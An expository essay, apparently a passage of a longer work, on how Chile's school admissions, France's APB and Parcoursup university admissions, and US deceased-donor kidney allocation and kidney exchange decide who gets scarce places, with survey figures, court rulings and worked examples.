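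Chile could admit pupils on merit without letting schools select them, because a ministry can rank applicants by marks, with no interview and no discretion for the head teacher. An earlier bill, before the Senate in 2025, came closer to such a system. It would have let schools with demanding academic standards fill up to 80 per cent of their places by academic criteria, instead of 30 per cent. Other schools could have added verifiable criteria unrelated to performance, although heads could also have assigned up to 5 per cent of places themselves in exceptional cases. Libertad y Desarrollo thought that bill too limited.

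Mutual choice gives schools more power because they would describe their own procedures. The government answers that schools would only check criteria before the ministry assigned places centrally, and that the interviews would be informative. The June text gave the interviews a stronger purpose, to make a family's commitment to the school's project count in practice. If a head teacher can judge that commitment from a conversation, the school regains some of the discretion it lost in 2015.

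Neither approach would add places at popular schools. In October 2026 the ministry's representative in Magallanes, Chile's southernmost region, said the latest results were a reason to review the system. La Prensa Austral's *Admisión escolar 2027* (2026) reports that only 1,828 of the region's 4,062 applicants got their first choice. Selecting by marks or interviews would change which children missed out on their first choice but would do little to reduce their number.

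### What parents told researchers

Bravo's survey suggests that many parents share the government's view of the draw. Researchers questioned 959 parents, mostly by WhatsApp, on June 24, 2026, the day the government submitted its bill. Universidad del Desarrollo, where Bravo is vice-dean of education, published the survey, and the report lists no outside sponsor. Bravo is not neutral, since he recommends reform.

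| Parents' answers | Public schools | Subsidised private schools |
|---|---|---|
| A draw for scarce places is not fair at all | 56% | 61% |
| It is moderately or very fair | 39% | 35% |
| Certain schools should consider marks | 83% | 80% |
| Schools should be able to use their own supervised system | 80% | 78% |
| Schools should be able to interview parents to describe their project | 88% | 91% |

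Substantial and similar majorities in both groups of parents opposed the draw and supported the use of marks. But the questionnaire probably inflated support for the reforms. Parents could agree strongly, agree moderately or disagree strongly, so those with mild doubts had no suitable answer except "don't know". The question on interviews also described them as a way to explain the school's project. A parent could welcome such a conversation and still object if the school rejected her child because of it.

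Universidad del Desarrollo's 2025 report cites another survey finding, from Salgado (2024), that 78 per cent of the public think it unfair for an excellent student to miss a place at a demanding school only because of a draw. The question mentions the high achiever who loses the draw but not the child who gets the place. People might answer differently if they had to choose between a draw and a specific method of selection, and were told who was likely to lose out under each.

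The ministry's own survey of applicants' parents, cited by Libertad y Desarrollo, helps to explain the resentment. About 69 per cent said they knew their first-choice school well, but only 42 per cent said this of their second choice and 35 per cent of their third. Most knew their third choice only by name. A child the ministry counts as placed in one of the family's preferences may therefore have been given a school the parents know almost nothing about.

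## France: university places drawn by lot

France has already switched from drawing lots for places to judging applicants' records, a change that Chile's Congress is debating. Until 2018 a national system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) used random numbers to decide who could enter some oversubscribed degree courses. The draws turned away few people, but they helped discredit the whole system. Under its successor, Parcoursup, university committees rank applicants, and many people distrust that too.

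### A right to enter and a limited number of places

The baccalauréat, the national exam at the end of secondary school, also gives a right of entry to university. A 1984 law opened the first stage of higher education to everyone who had passed it. Some programmes, including technical institutes and the preparatory classes for elite colleges, could still select their students, but most ordinary degrees could not. If one of these degrees had too many applicants, the rector, who runs education in each district for the state, had to choose by home address, family situation and applicants' stated preferences. Because the law ruled out any selection for these degrees, a pupil who had barely passed the exam had the same claim to a place in law or psychology as one with top marks.

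Officials had not always applied this principle evenly. *Admission post-bac et accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, estimates that in 2006 universities in the Paris region made 27 per cent of their enrolments outside the official procedure, often as favours. Elsewhere, many universities admitted students on a first-come, first-served basis, which helped the well informed. In 2009 the ministry extended APB, originally built for selective programmes, to most of higher education.

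### How APB ordered applicants

APB matched students to programmes with a version of deferred acceptance, which needs every programme to rank its applicants. Because universities could not do this for non-selective degrees, the ministry added a second algorithm that did it for them. In 2017 it used these criteria, in this order:

1. whether the applicant came from the programme's own district
2. how high she had placed it among her choices of ordinary degrees
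3. how high she had placed it among all her choices
4. whether she had a spouse, a partner or dependants
5. a random number

Suppose a sports science course has 100 places. In its district, 130 applicants put it first and 30 put it second, behind another degree. The 30 who put it second have no chance. If six of the 130 have a partner or dependants, they get in, and the other 124 draw lots for the remaining 94 places. Each has about a three-in-four chance, regardless of their marks.

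Under the second and third criteria, an applicant lost priority at a programme by ranking it lower, a fault that Boston had removed from its own system in 2005. Someone who listed five preparatory classes on APB and then a popular law degree as a fallback could be rejected from all six, because applicants who had ranked the law degree first had already filled it. The ministry still told applicants to rank their choices freely, though it occasionally warned them about degrees in high demand.

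### Few losers and a great deal of anger

In 2015 APB drew lots among about 40,000 final-year pupils who had ranked a degree in their own district first. It rejected 3,187 of them, nearly half in sports science. Most got an offer from lower on their lists, but about 700 ended up with no place because of the draw. In 2017, according to press figures used by the Cour des comptes, draws in 92 programmes kept 2,465 applicants out of their first choice. That year 541,204 people received an offer, and more than 86,000 applicants had none when the main round ended in July, so the draw can explain only a small part of that summer's disappointment.

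Officials had made matters worse by promising that some degrees had room for everyone. They marked these degrees with a green dot, and from 2016 pupils with a general baccalauréat had to list at least one. But 55 of the 1,511 green-dot degrees had to draw lots in the first round in 2017. The deputy education ombudsman said that families felt deceived.

He was speaking at a parliamentary hearing in November 2017, recorded in OPECST's *Les algorithmes au service de l'action publique* (2017). Brigitte Plateau, the ministry's head of higher education, told the same hearing that random selection had seemed the fairest method when officials had no information to rank applicants by, but that the public had not accepted it. She said it was hard to explain to rejected applicants that others with lower exam marks had got in. Her account suggests that many people never accepted the law's premise that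 marks should make no difference.

### What the courts and regulators objected to

In 2016 an administrative court in Bordeaux held that the draw had no legal basis, because the ministry had never issued the regulations that the 1984 law called for. The ministry responded with a circular in April 2017, between the two rounds of the presidential election. That September the Bordeaux court ordered the city's university to admit three students who had lost the draw for sports science.

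The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the circular in December. But it held that no law or principle forbade officials from drawing lots, as long as they did so only in exceptional cases, to choose among a limited number of candidates.

The data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to the automation. At the time, French law prohibited decisions with legal effects that rested solely on automated profiling. The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) found that software alone determined who could enter a non-selective degree and that nobody reconsidered a case when an applicant complained. The ministry's replies listed the legal criteria without mentioning an algorithm. The CNIL gave the ministry three months to provide for human intervention and to let applicants learn and contest the logic of the system. It didn't order an end to the draws,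 though human review is hard to apply to a lottery, because an official who re-examines a losing draw has nothing to reconsider unless the law provides another criterion.

In an October report, the Cour des comptes described a crisis of legitimacy but also thought APB had treated applicants more equally than the favours and queues that preceded it. Its main complaint was that the ministry had made up rules without legal authority. Until 2017, for example, pupils at French schools abroad had priority over everyone else, and students who wanted to change course often came last. Officials emailed changes to the software team in Toulouse after talking on the phone. The auditors accepted that the draw affected few people but considered the losers' sense of injustice legitimate.

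### Committees with spreadsheets

A law of March 8, 2018 replaced APB with Parcoursup.

| | APB in 2017 | Parcoursup in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ranks applicants for oversubscribed non-selective degrees | A national algorithm | A committee for each programme |
| What counts | District, order of choices, family situation, then chance | School record, skills and study plans, adjusted by quotas |
| Applicants' choices | Up to 24, ranked | Up to 10, unranked |
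| Offers | One at a time, in three rounds | Several at once, updated daily |

The committee judges how well each applicant's plans, record and skills fit the programme, and can make an offer conditional on extra support. A non-selective degree is still not allowed to refuse anyone, but it can leave an applicant on the waiting list, which amounts to a refusal if offers stop before her turn. The national algorithm then adjusts the committee's ranking to meet minimum shares of scholarship holders and limits on students from other districts.

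In OPECST's *Bilan du fonctionnement des algorithmes de la plateforme Parcoursup* (2018), the minister's chief of staff, Philippe Baptiste, said one aim of the reform was to put people back into the system. But some committees receive thousands of files, so the ministry offered them a spreadsheet that let them set weights for different marks, add the assessments of the applicant's teachers and enter their own score after reading the file. Half of all programmes used the spreadsheet in 2019, according to the Constitutional Council's explanation of its ruling on these tools, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020).

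Critics called these spreadsheets "local algorithms". Parcoursup's official ethics committee rejected the term, because the spreadsheets only prepared the admissions committees' deliberations and the law required those committees to examine each file. But a weighted sum of marks is an algorithm even if people can adjust the result, and counting maths double instead of French can change who gets in.

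Some of this supports Porter's argument that officials turn to mechanical rules when others distrust their judgement, although the number of files is probably enough to explain their use here. During the debates on the 2018 law, a senator complained that France was replacing one criticised national algorithm with many opaque local ones.

### What universities must publish

French law normally requires public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals. The 2018 law exempted the university committees to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Rejected applicants could ask how a committee had examined their files and why it had turned them down, but they could not get the weights in advance, and outsiders could not get them at all.

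UNEF, a students' union, asked several universities for their procedures and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand them over, but the Conseil d'État overturned that order in June 2019. The Defender of Rights, an official who handles complaints against public bodies, had recommended publication, arguing that applicants need to know the weights when they choose where to apply. In February 2020 the Cour des comptes found that the committees increasingly relied on automatic pre-ranking, and that the criteria on the website did not always match the settings they used.

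UNEF took the matter to the Constitutional Council, which ruled on April 3, 2020. The Council recognised for the first time a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, based on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. But it upheld most of the secrecy, reasoning that protecting the committees' independence was a legitimate aim and that no committee could base a decision solely on an algorithm.

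The Council's one condition was that every institution must publish, after each year's admissions, the criteria it used to examine applications and how far it used algorithms to do so. Institutions can do this in a report and don't have to release source code. Applicants can learn something from last year's criteria, but a committee may change them, and a general description isn't enough to recalculate a ranking. French applicants can see their place on a waiting list, but they can't check it as easily as New York parents can check a lottery result.

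### Eight years of human judgement

The surveys do not show that people came to trust admissions once committees took over. Le Monde's *Parcoursup dans le supérieur, parmi les admis, combien de satisfaits* (2022) reports a 2021 ministry poll of about a thousand new baccalauréat holders, in which 61 per cent thought the platform was unfair and did not treat all candidates alike. In the same poll, 82 per cent found it stressful, up from 77 per cent in 2020. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 10 février 2026* (2026), a deputy cites a 2022 poll in which 28 per cent of users considered the procedure fair.

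Later results are more mixed. Parcoursup's *Bilan de la procédure d'admission 2025* (2025) reports that 76 per cent of pupils found the procedure clear and 53 per cent found it transparent. But Institut CSA's *Baromètre Parcoursup 2025* (2025), the survey of 1,005 pupils behind these figures, also found that satisfaction with the application stage had fallen, even though pupils were getting more help. The annual polls began in 2020, so they can't show whether APB was more or less trusted in its last year.

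Official reviews reached similar conclusions. Vie publique's *Parcoursup comment regagner la confiance des usagers* (2023) summarises several that found technical improvements but growing rejection by users. Two members of the National Assembly, Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, called the platform a technical success and a political failure. Officially, only 38 of the 980,000 candidates in 2025 ended without a place, but thousands more left the platform without saying where they were going. The share of students failing their degrees had barely fallen since APB, and about as many changed course as before. AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026) highlights Courbon and Gumbs's finding that higher education had not become more socially balanced.

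Supporters of selection had argued that a draw admits people who are likely to fail and shuts out people who would succeed, a point the economist Julien Grenet made at the 2017 hearing. The unchanged failure rates do not refute this argument, because the draws had excluded only a few thousand people a year and replacing the draws could hardly change a national average. But the rates do count against the law's larger promise that matching students' profiles to programmes would help many more of them succeed.

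Some of the discontent comes from the reform's abolition of candidates' ranked lists of choices rather than from the committees. Without those lists, offers arrive over weeks. The economist Vincent Iehlé had warned parliament that strong pupils would collect up to ten offers while their classmates waited for them to decide. *Rapport au parlement du Comité Ethique et Scientifique de Parcoursup* (Lenoir, Berry and colleagues) reports that in the first year offers initially went out very quickly, then slowed sharply. Ranking has since partly returned. Parcoursup (2026) asked candidates to rank, between June 5 and 8, the choices they were still waiting for, to shorten the waiting lists before the written exams.

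### Did people reject chance, or was there too little room?

Plateau's testimony supports the view that the lottery failed because people will not accept chance in a decision this important. So does the size of the scandal, since few applicants lost the draw and selective programmes had always turned applicants away without a comparable crisis. But the French draw is a poor test of lotteries in general. It came last in a series of rules that were hard to find, partly unlawful and harmful to applicants who ranked honestly, and some losers had been told that their degree had room for everyone. A clearly explained draw with a secure legal basis might have met less resistance.

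The other explanation is that the draw exposed a shortage of places that no ranking rule could fix. A representative of the student federation FAGE told the 2017 hearing that APB was a symptom of this shortage. The 2016 results are good evidence for this explanation. In 2015, several hundred applicants missed a place in law, psychology or first-year health studies although they came from the right district and had ranked the subject first. In 2016, every such applicant got an offer in the first round. The ministry had also begun requiring applicants for these subjects to list several sites, but the Cour des comptes attributes the result mainly to extra places. Courbon and Gumbs likewise describe Parcoursup as a scapegoat for the underfunding of public universities.

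Shortage explains why some applicants had to be disappointed and why replacing the draw did not bring calm, but not why losing to a random number caused more outrage than losing to a selection panel. The disagreement over marks seems to explain that better. The law said that all baccalauréat holders had equal claims, but many families, and increasingly the universities, did not believe it. Between 2012 and 2016, the number of degrees on APB that selected their students rose from 232 to 409. When places ran out, the draw applied the principle of equal claims literally, and the government abandoned both the principle and the draw.

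That choice ended the argument over random numbers and moved the dispute to how committees judge applicants. Even the marks are now in question, because teachers at different schools grade differently. Courbon and Gumbs want universities to publish their local algorithms and any criteria that eliminate applicants automatically. They also recommend a common grading standard for all secondary schools and hiding each applicant's school from the committees.

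## Kidneys from deceased donors: negotiating a formula

The American transplant network spent ten years deciding who should get kidneys from deceased donors and held public meetings on the question, whereas French officials had sometimes changed admission rules over the phone. The network's new formula replaced an older one on December 4, 2014, according to the research institute Data & Society. About 90,000 patients wait for such a kidney each year. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, can keep them alive, but a fifth of patients die within a year of starting it.

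The main account of the negotiation is *Voices in the Code* (2022) by David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software. He summarised it at a panel transcribed by Hendrix (2023), under the same title, and says more in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. He argues that public involvement changed the formula and produced a "mutually tolerable compromise". Since then people have fought over how far kidneys should travel, how race enters the calculations, and whether the organisations that hand out kidneys have to follow the ranking.

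### How the system ranks patients

When someone dies and leaves a usable kidney, a regional procurement organisation enters the donor's details into national matching software. The software removes incompatible patients and ranks the rest in a numbered list, the match run. As Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, explain, the organisation then works down the list, contacting each patient's hospital until one accepts the kidney for that patient. (Living donors who don't match the relative they want to help can use a separate system of swaps.)

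The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network, and the nonprofit UNOS runs the software under contract.

Before December 2014, the ranking depended heavily on waiting time, which began on the day a doctor put the patient on the list. Patients with good medical care joined early, often before they needed dialysis. Others spent years on dialysis before a doctor listed them, and those years did not count as waiting time. Robinson says the patients who joined early were disproportionately white, while Black Americans suffered kidney failure at three to four times the rate of white Americans.

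The old rule also wasted some of the benefit of each kidney. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) explains that a young donor's kidney might go to an old patient with few years to live, while an old donor's kidney might go to a young patient who would later need another.

### The committee that chose without a formula

Robinson traces the public's role in these decisions to Seattle in the early 1960s. Belding Scribner, a doctor there, had made long-term dialysis possible but had only a handful of machines. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and then seven anonymous laypeople chose among the eligible patients without instructions on which criteria to use.

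*Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the committee favoured male breadwinners with children. *Slate* later published Robinson's account of the backlash, and *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) reproduces part of it. Two scholars wrote that the committee judged people by its own middle-class suburban values and the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The committee lasted only a few years. In 1972 Congress ended the rationing of dialysis by paying for everyone who needed it, but spending could not end the shortage of kidneys.

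Robinson admires the committee for admitting that the choice was a moral one. The backlash also fits Porter's view that mechanical rules appeal most where people distrust decision-makers' judgement.

### The plan to maximise years of life

The first proposal for the new formula was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most life from it:

life-years gained = expected years with the transplant − expected years on dialysis

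Many doctors liked this because it counts a year of life the same for everyone. The difference is usually larger for young patients, so the plan would have redirected many kidneys from older patients to younger ones.

In February 2007, hundreds of people met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the proposed formula. They included surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors. Analysts had prepared charts showing who would gain and lose. Patients in their twenties would get 23 per cent of the kidneys instead of 7 per cent, while the share going to patients in their fifties would fall by roughly half.

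The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had looked after his health for decades, and his kidneys were only now close to failing. He argued that the plan would punish him for not needing a transplant sooner.

Others objected that the plan favoured people who were already healthy, since they could expect to live longer with a new kidney. Patients with diabetes or other illnesses, who had more often lacked good care, would lose out. Maximising life-years counts every year equally but gives patients very unequal chances of a transplant. Supporters and opponents therefore disagreed about what should be equal, and better survival estimates could not have resolved that disagreement.

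The network replaced the life-years plan with what Stanford HAI calls the 20/80 proposal. It reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, and gave the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Robinson says this would have recovered much of the lost benefit while leaving each age group's chances roughly as they were. But the government argued that this explicit use of age broke the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes with federal funding. The proposal was blocked on those grounds, even though it would have been much better for older patients than the life-years plan.

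### What the 2014 rule counts

The final rule kept a special arrangement for the best kidneys and dropped age-matching for the others. It has four main parts.

The Kidney Donor Profile Index estimates how long a kidney will last. A lower percentage means a better kidney. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) lists the index's ten original inputs: the donor's age, height, weight, diabetes, high blood pressure, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), hepatitis C status, ethnicity, cause of death, and whether the donor was declared dead after the heart stopped. The rule divides kidneys into four bands, 0–20, 21–34, 35–85 and 86–100 per cent, each with its own order of priority.

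**Expected survival.** Another score estimates how long the patient will live after a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. The 20 per cent of patients with the longest expected survival get priority over other adults for kidneys in the best band, though some groups, such as patients who are extremely hard to match, come before them. The score does not affect who gets the other kidneys.

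Patients earn one point for each year of waiting time, counted from the day they started dialysis, even if they joined the list much later. Those not yet on dialysis can start earning points once they are listed and their kidney function falls below a set level.

Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave people with antibodies that would attack most donated kidneys. These patients get extra points, which rise steeply with the share of donors their antibodies rule out: 6.71 for 90 to 94 per cent, 24.4 for 98 per cent, and 202.1 for 100 per cent.

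Suppose three invented patients live near the donor's hospital and could all use the kidney.

| | Dev, 29 | Gloria, 48 | Frank, 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years with a transplant | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| Expected years on dialysis | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| Life-years gained | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| In the top fifth for expected survival | yes | no | no |
| Years since starting dialysis | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Donors ruled out by antibodies | none | 92% | none |
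| Points under the 2014 rule | 1 | 3 + 6.71 = 9.71 | 5 |

A rule that maximised only life-years would rank Dev first, Gloria second and Frank third for every kidney. The 2014 rule gives the same order for kidneys in the best band, because Dev's expected survival puts him first. For any other kidney, the order is Gloria, Frank, Dev. If Frank joined the list only two years ago, the old count would have given him two points for waiting instead of five.

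The network compromised between the two sides. The best kidneys go to the patients in whom they should last longest, and the rest go mainly to people who have waited longest or are hardest to match.

### Who gained

Robinson showed the panel a chart of transplant rates among listed patients of different races. The rates converged after 2014, which he read as a reduction in racial inequity, at least for the period covered. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis probably helped, but the new rule also let patients with blood type B receive some kidneys from type A donors. Type B is about twice as common among Black Americans as among people of European ancestry, according to He and colleagues.

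Robinson also reports that the total benefit from transplants rose, while each age group's chances of getting a kidney did not change profoundly. Grawe's side had therefore won most of what it asked for. Many of the experts who had wanted to maximise benefit were still angry years later.

### Boundaries on the map

Robinson found very little about geography in the voluminous records of the debate. The rule offered most kidneys first to patients in the donor's local area, and the boundaries of these areas were largely arbitrary. According to Stanford HAI, waiting times were up to 20 times as long in some areas as in others. Wealthy patients could join several lists and travel to wherever a kidney became available first.

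In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung transplant, sued because a lung from just across the New Jersey border could go to a less sick patient there. Robinson contrasts the decade of deliberation over kidneys with the few days a court took to act on geography. The lawsuit led the network to begin replacing its fixed areas with circles around the donor's hospital. It approved the change for kidneys in December 2019 (OPTN, *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region in Kidney Allocation Policy*, 2019), and circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles came into use on March 15, 2021.

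Kidneys now travel further. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* reports that after the change, the share of transplanted kidneys that stayed in the local area fell from 71 to 42 per cent, and average time in cold storage rose from 17 to 19.6 hours.

Places with many donors had reason to object. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that sharing organs widely reduces waste but can still leave such regions worse off. Suppose two regions have equal numbers of patients. Separately, one transplants 55 kidneys a year and the other 35. If pooling saves eight kidneys that would have been wasted, there are 98 to share. Treating all patients equally gives each region 49, so the first region loses six. A split of 57 and 41 would leave both regions better off, but patients in the second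 would have a lower chance of a transplant because of where they live. Okada recommends adjusting priorities so that no region loses by joining. Someone who thinks donated organs belong to the whole nation could reject that condition on principle.

### Two race terms

Race entered the calculations in two places. One was the estimate of kidney function, which doctors base on the level of creatinine in the blood. A widely used equation multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. Patients who were not on dialysis could start accumulating waiting time when their estimate fell to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 came out at about 21, so her kidney function had to decline further before her waiting time began. In 2023 the network began restoring the waiting time that Black patients had lost this way.

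The donor index also included race and rated kidneys from Black donors as likely to fail sooner. The network's Minority Affairs Committee argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for genetics. On October 31, 2024, the network removed race and hepatitis C from the index.

He and colleagues compared the year before that change with the year after it. The share of best-band kidneys that came from Black donors rose from 6.9 to 16.9 per cent, and hospitals used 71.5 per cent of all kidneys from Black donors, up from 66.9 per cent. But within most bands, the share they used fell, for example from 78.9 to 72.6 per cent in the 35–85 band. Surgeons may still have been discounting these kidneys out of habit, or they may have seen medical differences that the new index leaves out. The data can't distinguish between the two.

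In both cases the network changed a measurement that the 2014 rule had adopted from earlier medical practice. The negotiators had argued about how much waiting time should count, but few of them discussed the equation that helped determine a patient's waiting time.

### A single score, and why work on it stopped

The 2014 rule sorts patients into classes before comparing their points, so a small difference can greatly change a patient's rank. For example, a patient just outside a 250-mile circle may rank below everyone inside it. The network planned to replace the classes with "continuous distribution", in which each patient would get a single score combining points for waiting time, distance, expected survival and other factors.

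Lungs moved to such a score in 2023. The kidney committee was still developing its version in 2024, when it turned to the problem of unused kidneys (OPTN, 2024). In August 2025 HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that procurement organisations were often ignoring the existing ranking, and that the network had to deal with this more basic problem first.

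### Kidneys offered out of sequence

When a procurement organisation goes out of sequence, it stops following the match run and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept it. That hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients. Hospitals that were next in line may never learn that a kidney was available.

Yu and colleagues counted 328 such transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 per cent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Organisations also stopped following the list much sooner, typically at about the 466th patient in 2020 and about the 29th in 2024.

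The share has since fallen to 16.8 per cent for the year to October 2025, from 20.2 per cent the year before, according to He and colleagues. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the share for all organs fell from 19 per cent in 2024 to 15.2 per cent in June 2025.

AOPO, the procurement organisations' trade association, defends the practice as a way to save kidneys that might otherwise go unused. Kidneys deteriorate in storage, hospitals turn many down, and more now come from older or sicker donors. The network's own committee leaders were sympathetic, and in OPTN (2025) they called the problem systemic, because the ranking was not equipped for such complex donors and federal rules pushed organisations to recover more marginal organs. The figures give this some support. In the year to October 2025, organisations placed 30.7 per cent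 of kidneys in the worst quality band out of sequence, but only 5.6 per cent of those in the best.

To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same person should be similar in quality, and one of each pair had been placed by following the ranking.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
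|---|---|---|
| Median years on dialysis, among those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Got a transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |

The kidneys placed out of sequence spent nearly five hours longer in storage, and 86 per cent went to a different hospital from the one that had accepted the first kidney. Patients and transplants survived about equally well in both groups.

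The comparison is limited because it leaves out donors whose kidneys were both hard to place, and going out of sequence to rescue a kidney is easier to justify in those cases. The paired kidneys also differed slightly, since 58 per cent of those placed out of sequence were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant. But these differences hardly explain why going out of sequence favoured patients with private insurance and less time on dialysis. The old waiting-time rule had also favoured those patients, so the practice partly undid what the negotiators had agreed in 2014.

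It is less certain whether the practice saves kidneys. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* reports that the proportion of unused organs rose as the practice spread. That counts against the claim that bypassing prevents waste, but given the changes in donors, waste might have risen even more without it.

### The federal response

HRSA (2025) responded on February 21 by directing the network to define what counts as an offer, plan how to enforce the ranking, and show the public how often procurement organisations skipped patients. The organisations had justified this with a regulation about avoiding waste. The health department's lawyers replied that the regulation lets a hospital reassign an organ that its intended patient can't use, but does not let a procurement organisation skip patients on the list.

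The government launched a public dashboard in August 2025. By January 2026 it had compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and three draft proposals from a working group, including one for an official fast track for kidneys that are hard to place, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In April the working group presented the network's board with a standard definition of an offer and criteria for the fast track (OPTN, 2026). If the network adopts the fast track, some of today's violations will become legal exceptions, with conditions that outsiders can check.

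Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired study, says there is little debate that some such pathway is needed. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), he attributes the workarounds to outside pressures that don't match the system's shared goals. Those pressures may increase. In October 2026 a Florida judge cleared the way for a federal rule meant to remove poorly performing procurement organisations. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* warns that the rule could cause more turmoil.

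A single score would not necessarily end the practice. HRSA (2026) says that out-of-sequence lung allocations increased after lungs moved to continuous distribution.

### Did participation make the result acceptable?

Robinson makes a strong case that participation affected the rule. His best evidence is that the experts wanted one formula and got "something profoundly different". He adds that people at the meetings changed one another's minds about what was fair. But patients did not change the rule alone, because the government's legal objection stopped the 20/80 proposal.

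The evidence that participation made people accept the rule is weaker. The major disputes since 2014 have not been about the balance between young and old, so that argument may be settled. But the compromise left most age groups' chances almost unchanged, and people might have accepted such a mild change without any meetings. It would take an experiment to separate the effect of having a say from the effect of a tolerable outcome. A single score would require the network to weigh expected survival against waiting time again, which could revive the dispute.

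Geography and the race terms fit Robinson's account fairly well. He says an algorithm draws moral attention to the parts that people can easily adjust, and the negotiators had mostly left these two questions alone. Out-of-sequence offers are harder to reconcile with his claim because they override the agreed ranking itself. The compromise was reached in public, but it did not bind the organisations that had to carry it out when they faced other pressures. Many skipped patients never find out that they were skipped, so their silence does not show acceptance.

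People with more authority can also overrule participants. In a letter about lung allocation, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of a committee that included clinicians and community representatives. Robinson likewise writes of the court's role in geography that "knowledge and participation don't always mean power."

He also acknowledges that outreach was haphazard. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist heard because his kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. Attending required time and travel, which excluded many of the people with most at stake. One UNOS executive privately compared public participation to hanging a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. The analysts who write the plain-language summaries and draw the charts also gain power over the debate, although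 most patients could not join it without them.

Robinson doesn't assume that the public will choose well. Surveys suggest that people would put former alcoholics lower on the list for livers even if they would benefit more from the transplant. He also calls numbers a "moral anesthetic", because saying that one patient had more points makes a cruel choice feel like arithmetic. He thinks this is sometimes useful, since somebody has to choose, but it can also stop people from asking what the numbers leave out.

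Robinson thinks the most important omission is how patients get onto the list. Regulators judge hospitals by their transplant outcomes, so a hospital has a reason to refuse a patient who lives alone or can't easily travel to check-ups. He heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." Even a fair ranking doesn't help patients whom no hospital will list.

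## Kidney exchange: an algorithm that adds transplants

The 2014 formula could only divide up the kidneys that deceased donors left. Kidney exchange uses living donors, and its algorithm arranges transplants that would not otherwise happen. *Kidney Paired Exchange* (Ong and Kumar, 2022) reports that about one in three potential living donors is incompatible with the patient they want to help. They may have the wrong blood type, or the patient may have antibodies against their tissue. An exchange lets these patients trade donors. Most people who take part gain, which may explain why exchange has caused less conflict than the waiting list. But an exchange can rarely match everyone, so somebody still has to decide which patients come first.

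### Swaps, cycles and chains

If a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and a patient with type B has a donor of type A, neither donor can give a kidney to their own patient, but they can swap recipients. *Paired kidney donation* recounts that surgeons in South Korea performed the first such swap in 1991. The United States has had a national pilot programme since 2010, with rules described in OPTN (2023). Hospitals and private organisations there also run exchanges.

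A longer cycle works the same way. The first pair's donor gives to the second patient, the second pair's donor gives to the third patient, and so on until the last donor gives to the first patient. Surgeons do all the operations at once because otherwise a donor whose relative already had a new kidney could back out, and the patient he was supposed to help would have given up her own donor for nothing. Programmes therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Longer ones are possible but demanding. In June 2026 a Turkish university hospital completed an eight-way liver exchange, which took 16 simultaneous operations and 22 hours, according to Boston College's *Groundbreaking achievement* (2026).

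A chain begins when a donor with no patient of their own gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own donor gives to the next patient, and the chain continues until a donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits, as a "bridge donor", to continue it later. The operations don't have to be simultaneous because, if a bridge donor backs out, the next patient misses a transplant but still has a donor to offer in another exchange. Roth (2026), in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*, credits the first non-simultaneous chain, which began in 2007 with a donor named Matt Jones, to the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, founded in Toledo, Ohio.

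### How the computer chooses

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, describe the standard method. The software first works out which donors could give to which patients and lists every possible cycle and chain up to the permitted length. Each transplant has a weight, and the weight of a cycle or chain c, written w(c), is the total for its transplants. Let x(c) be 1 if the programme carries out c and 0 if it does not. The computer then chooses the values of x(c) that

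maximise Σ w(c) · x(c)

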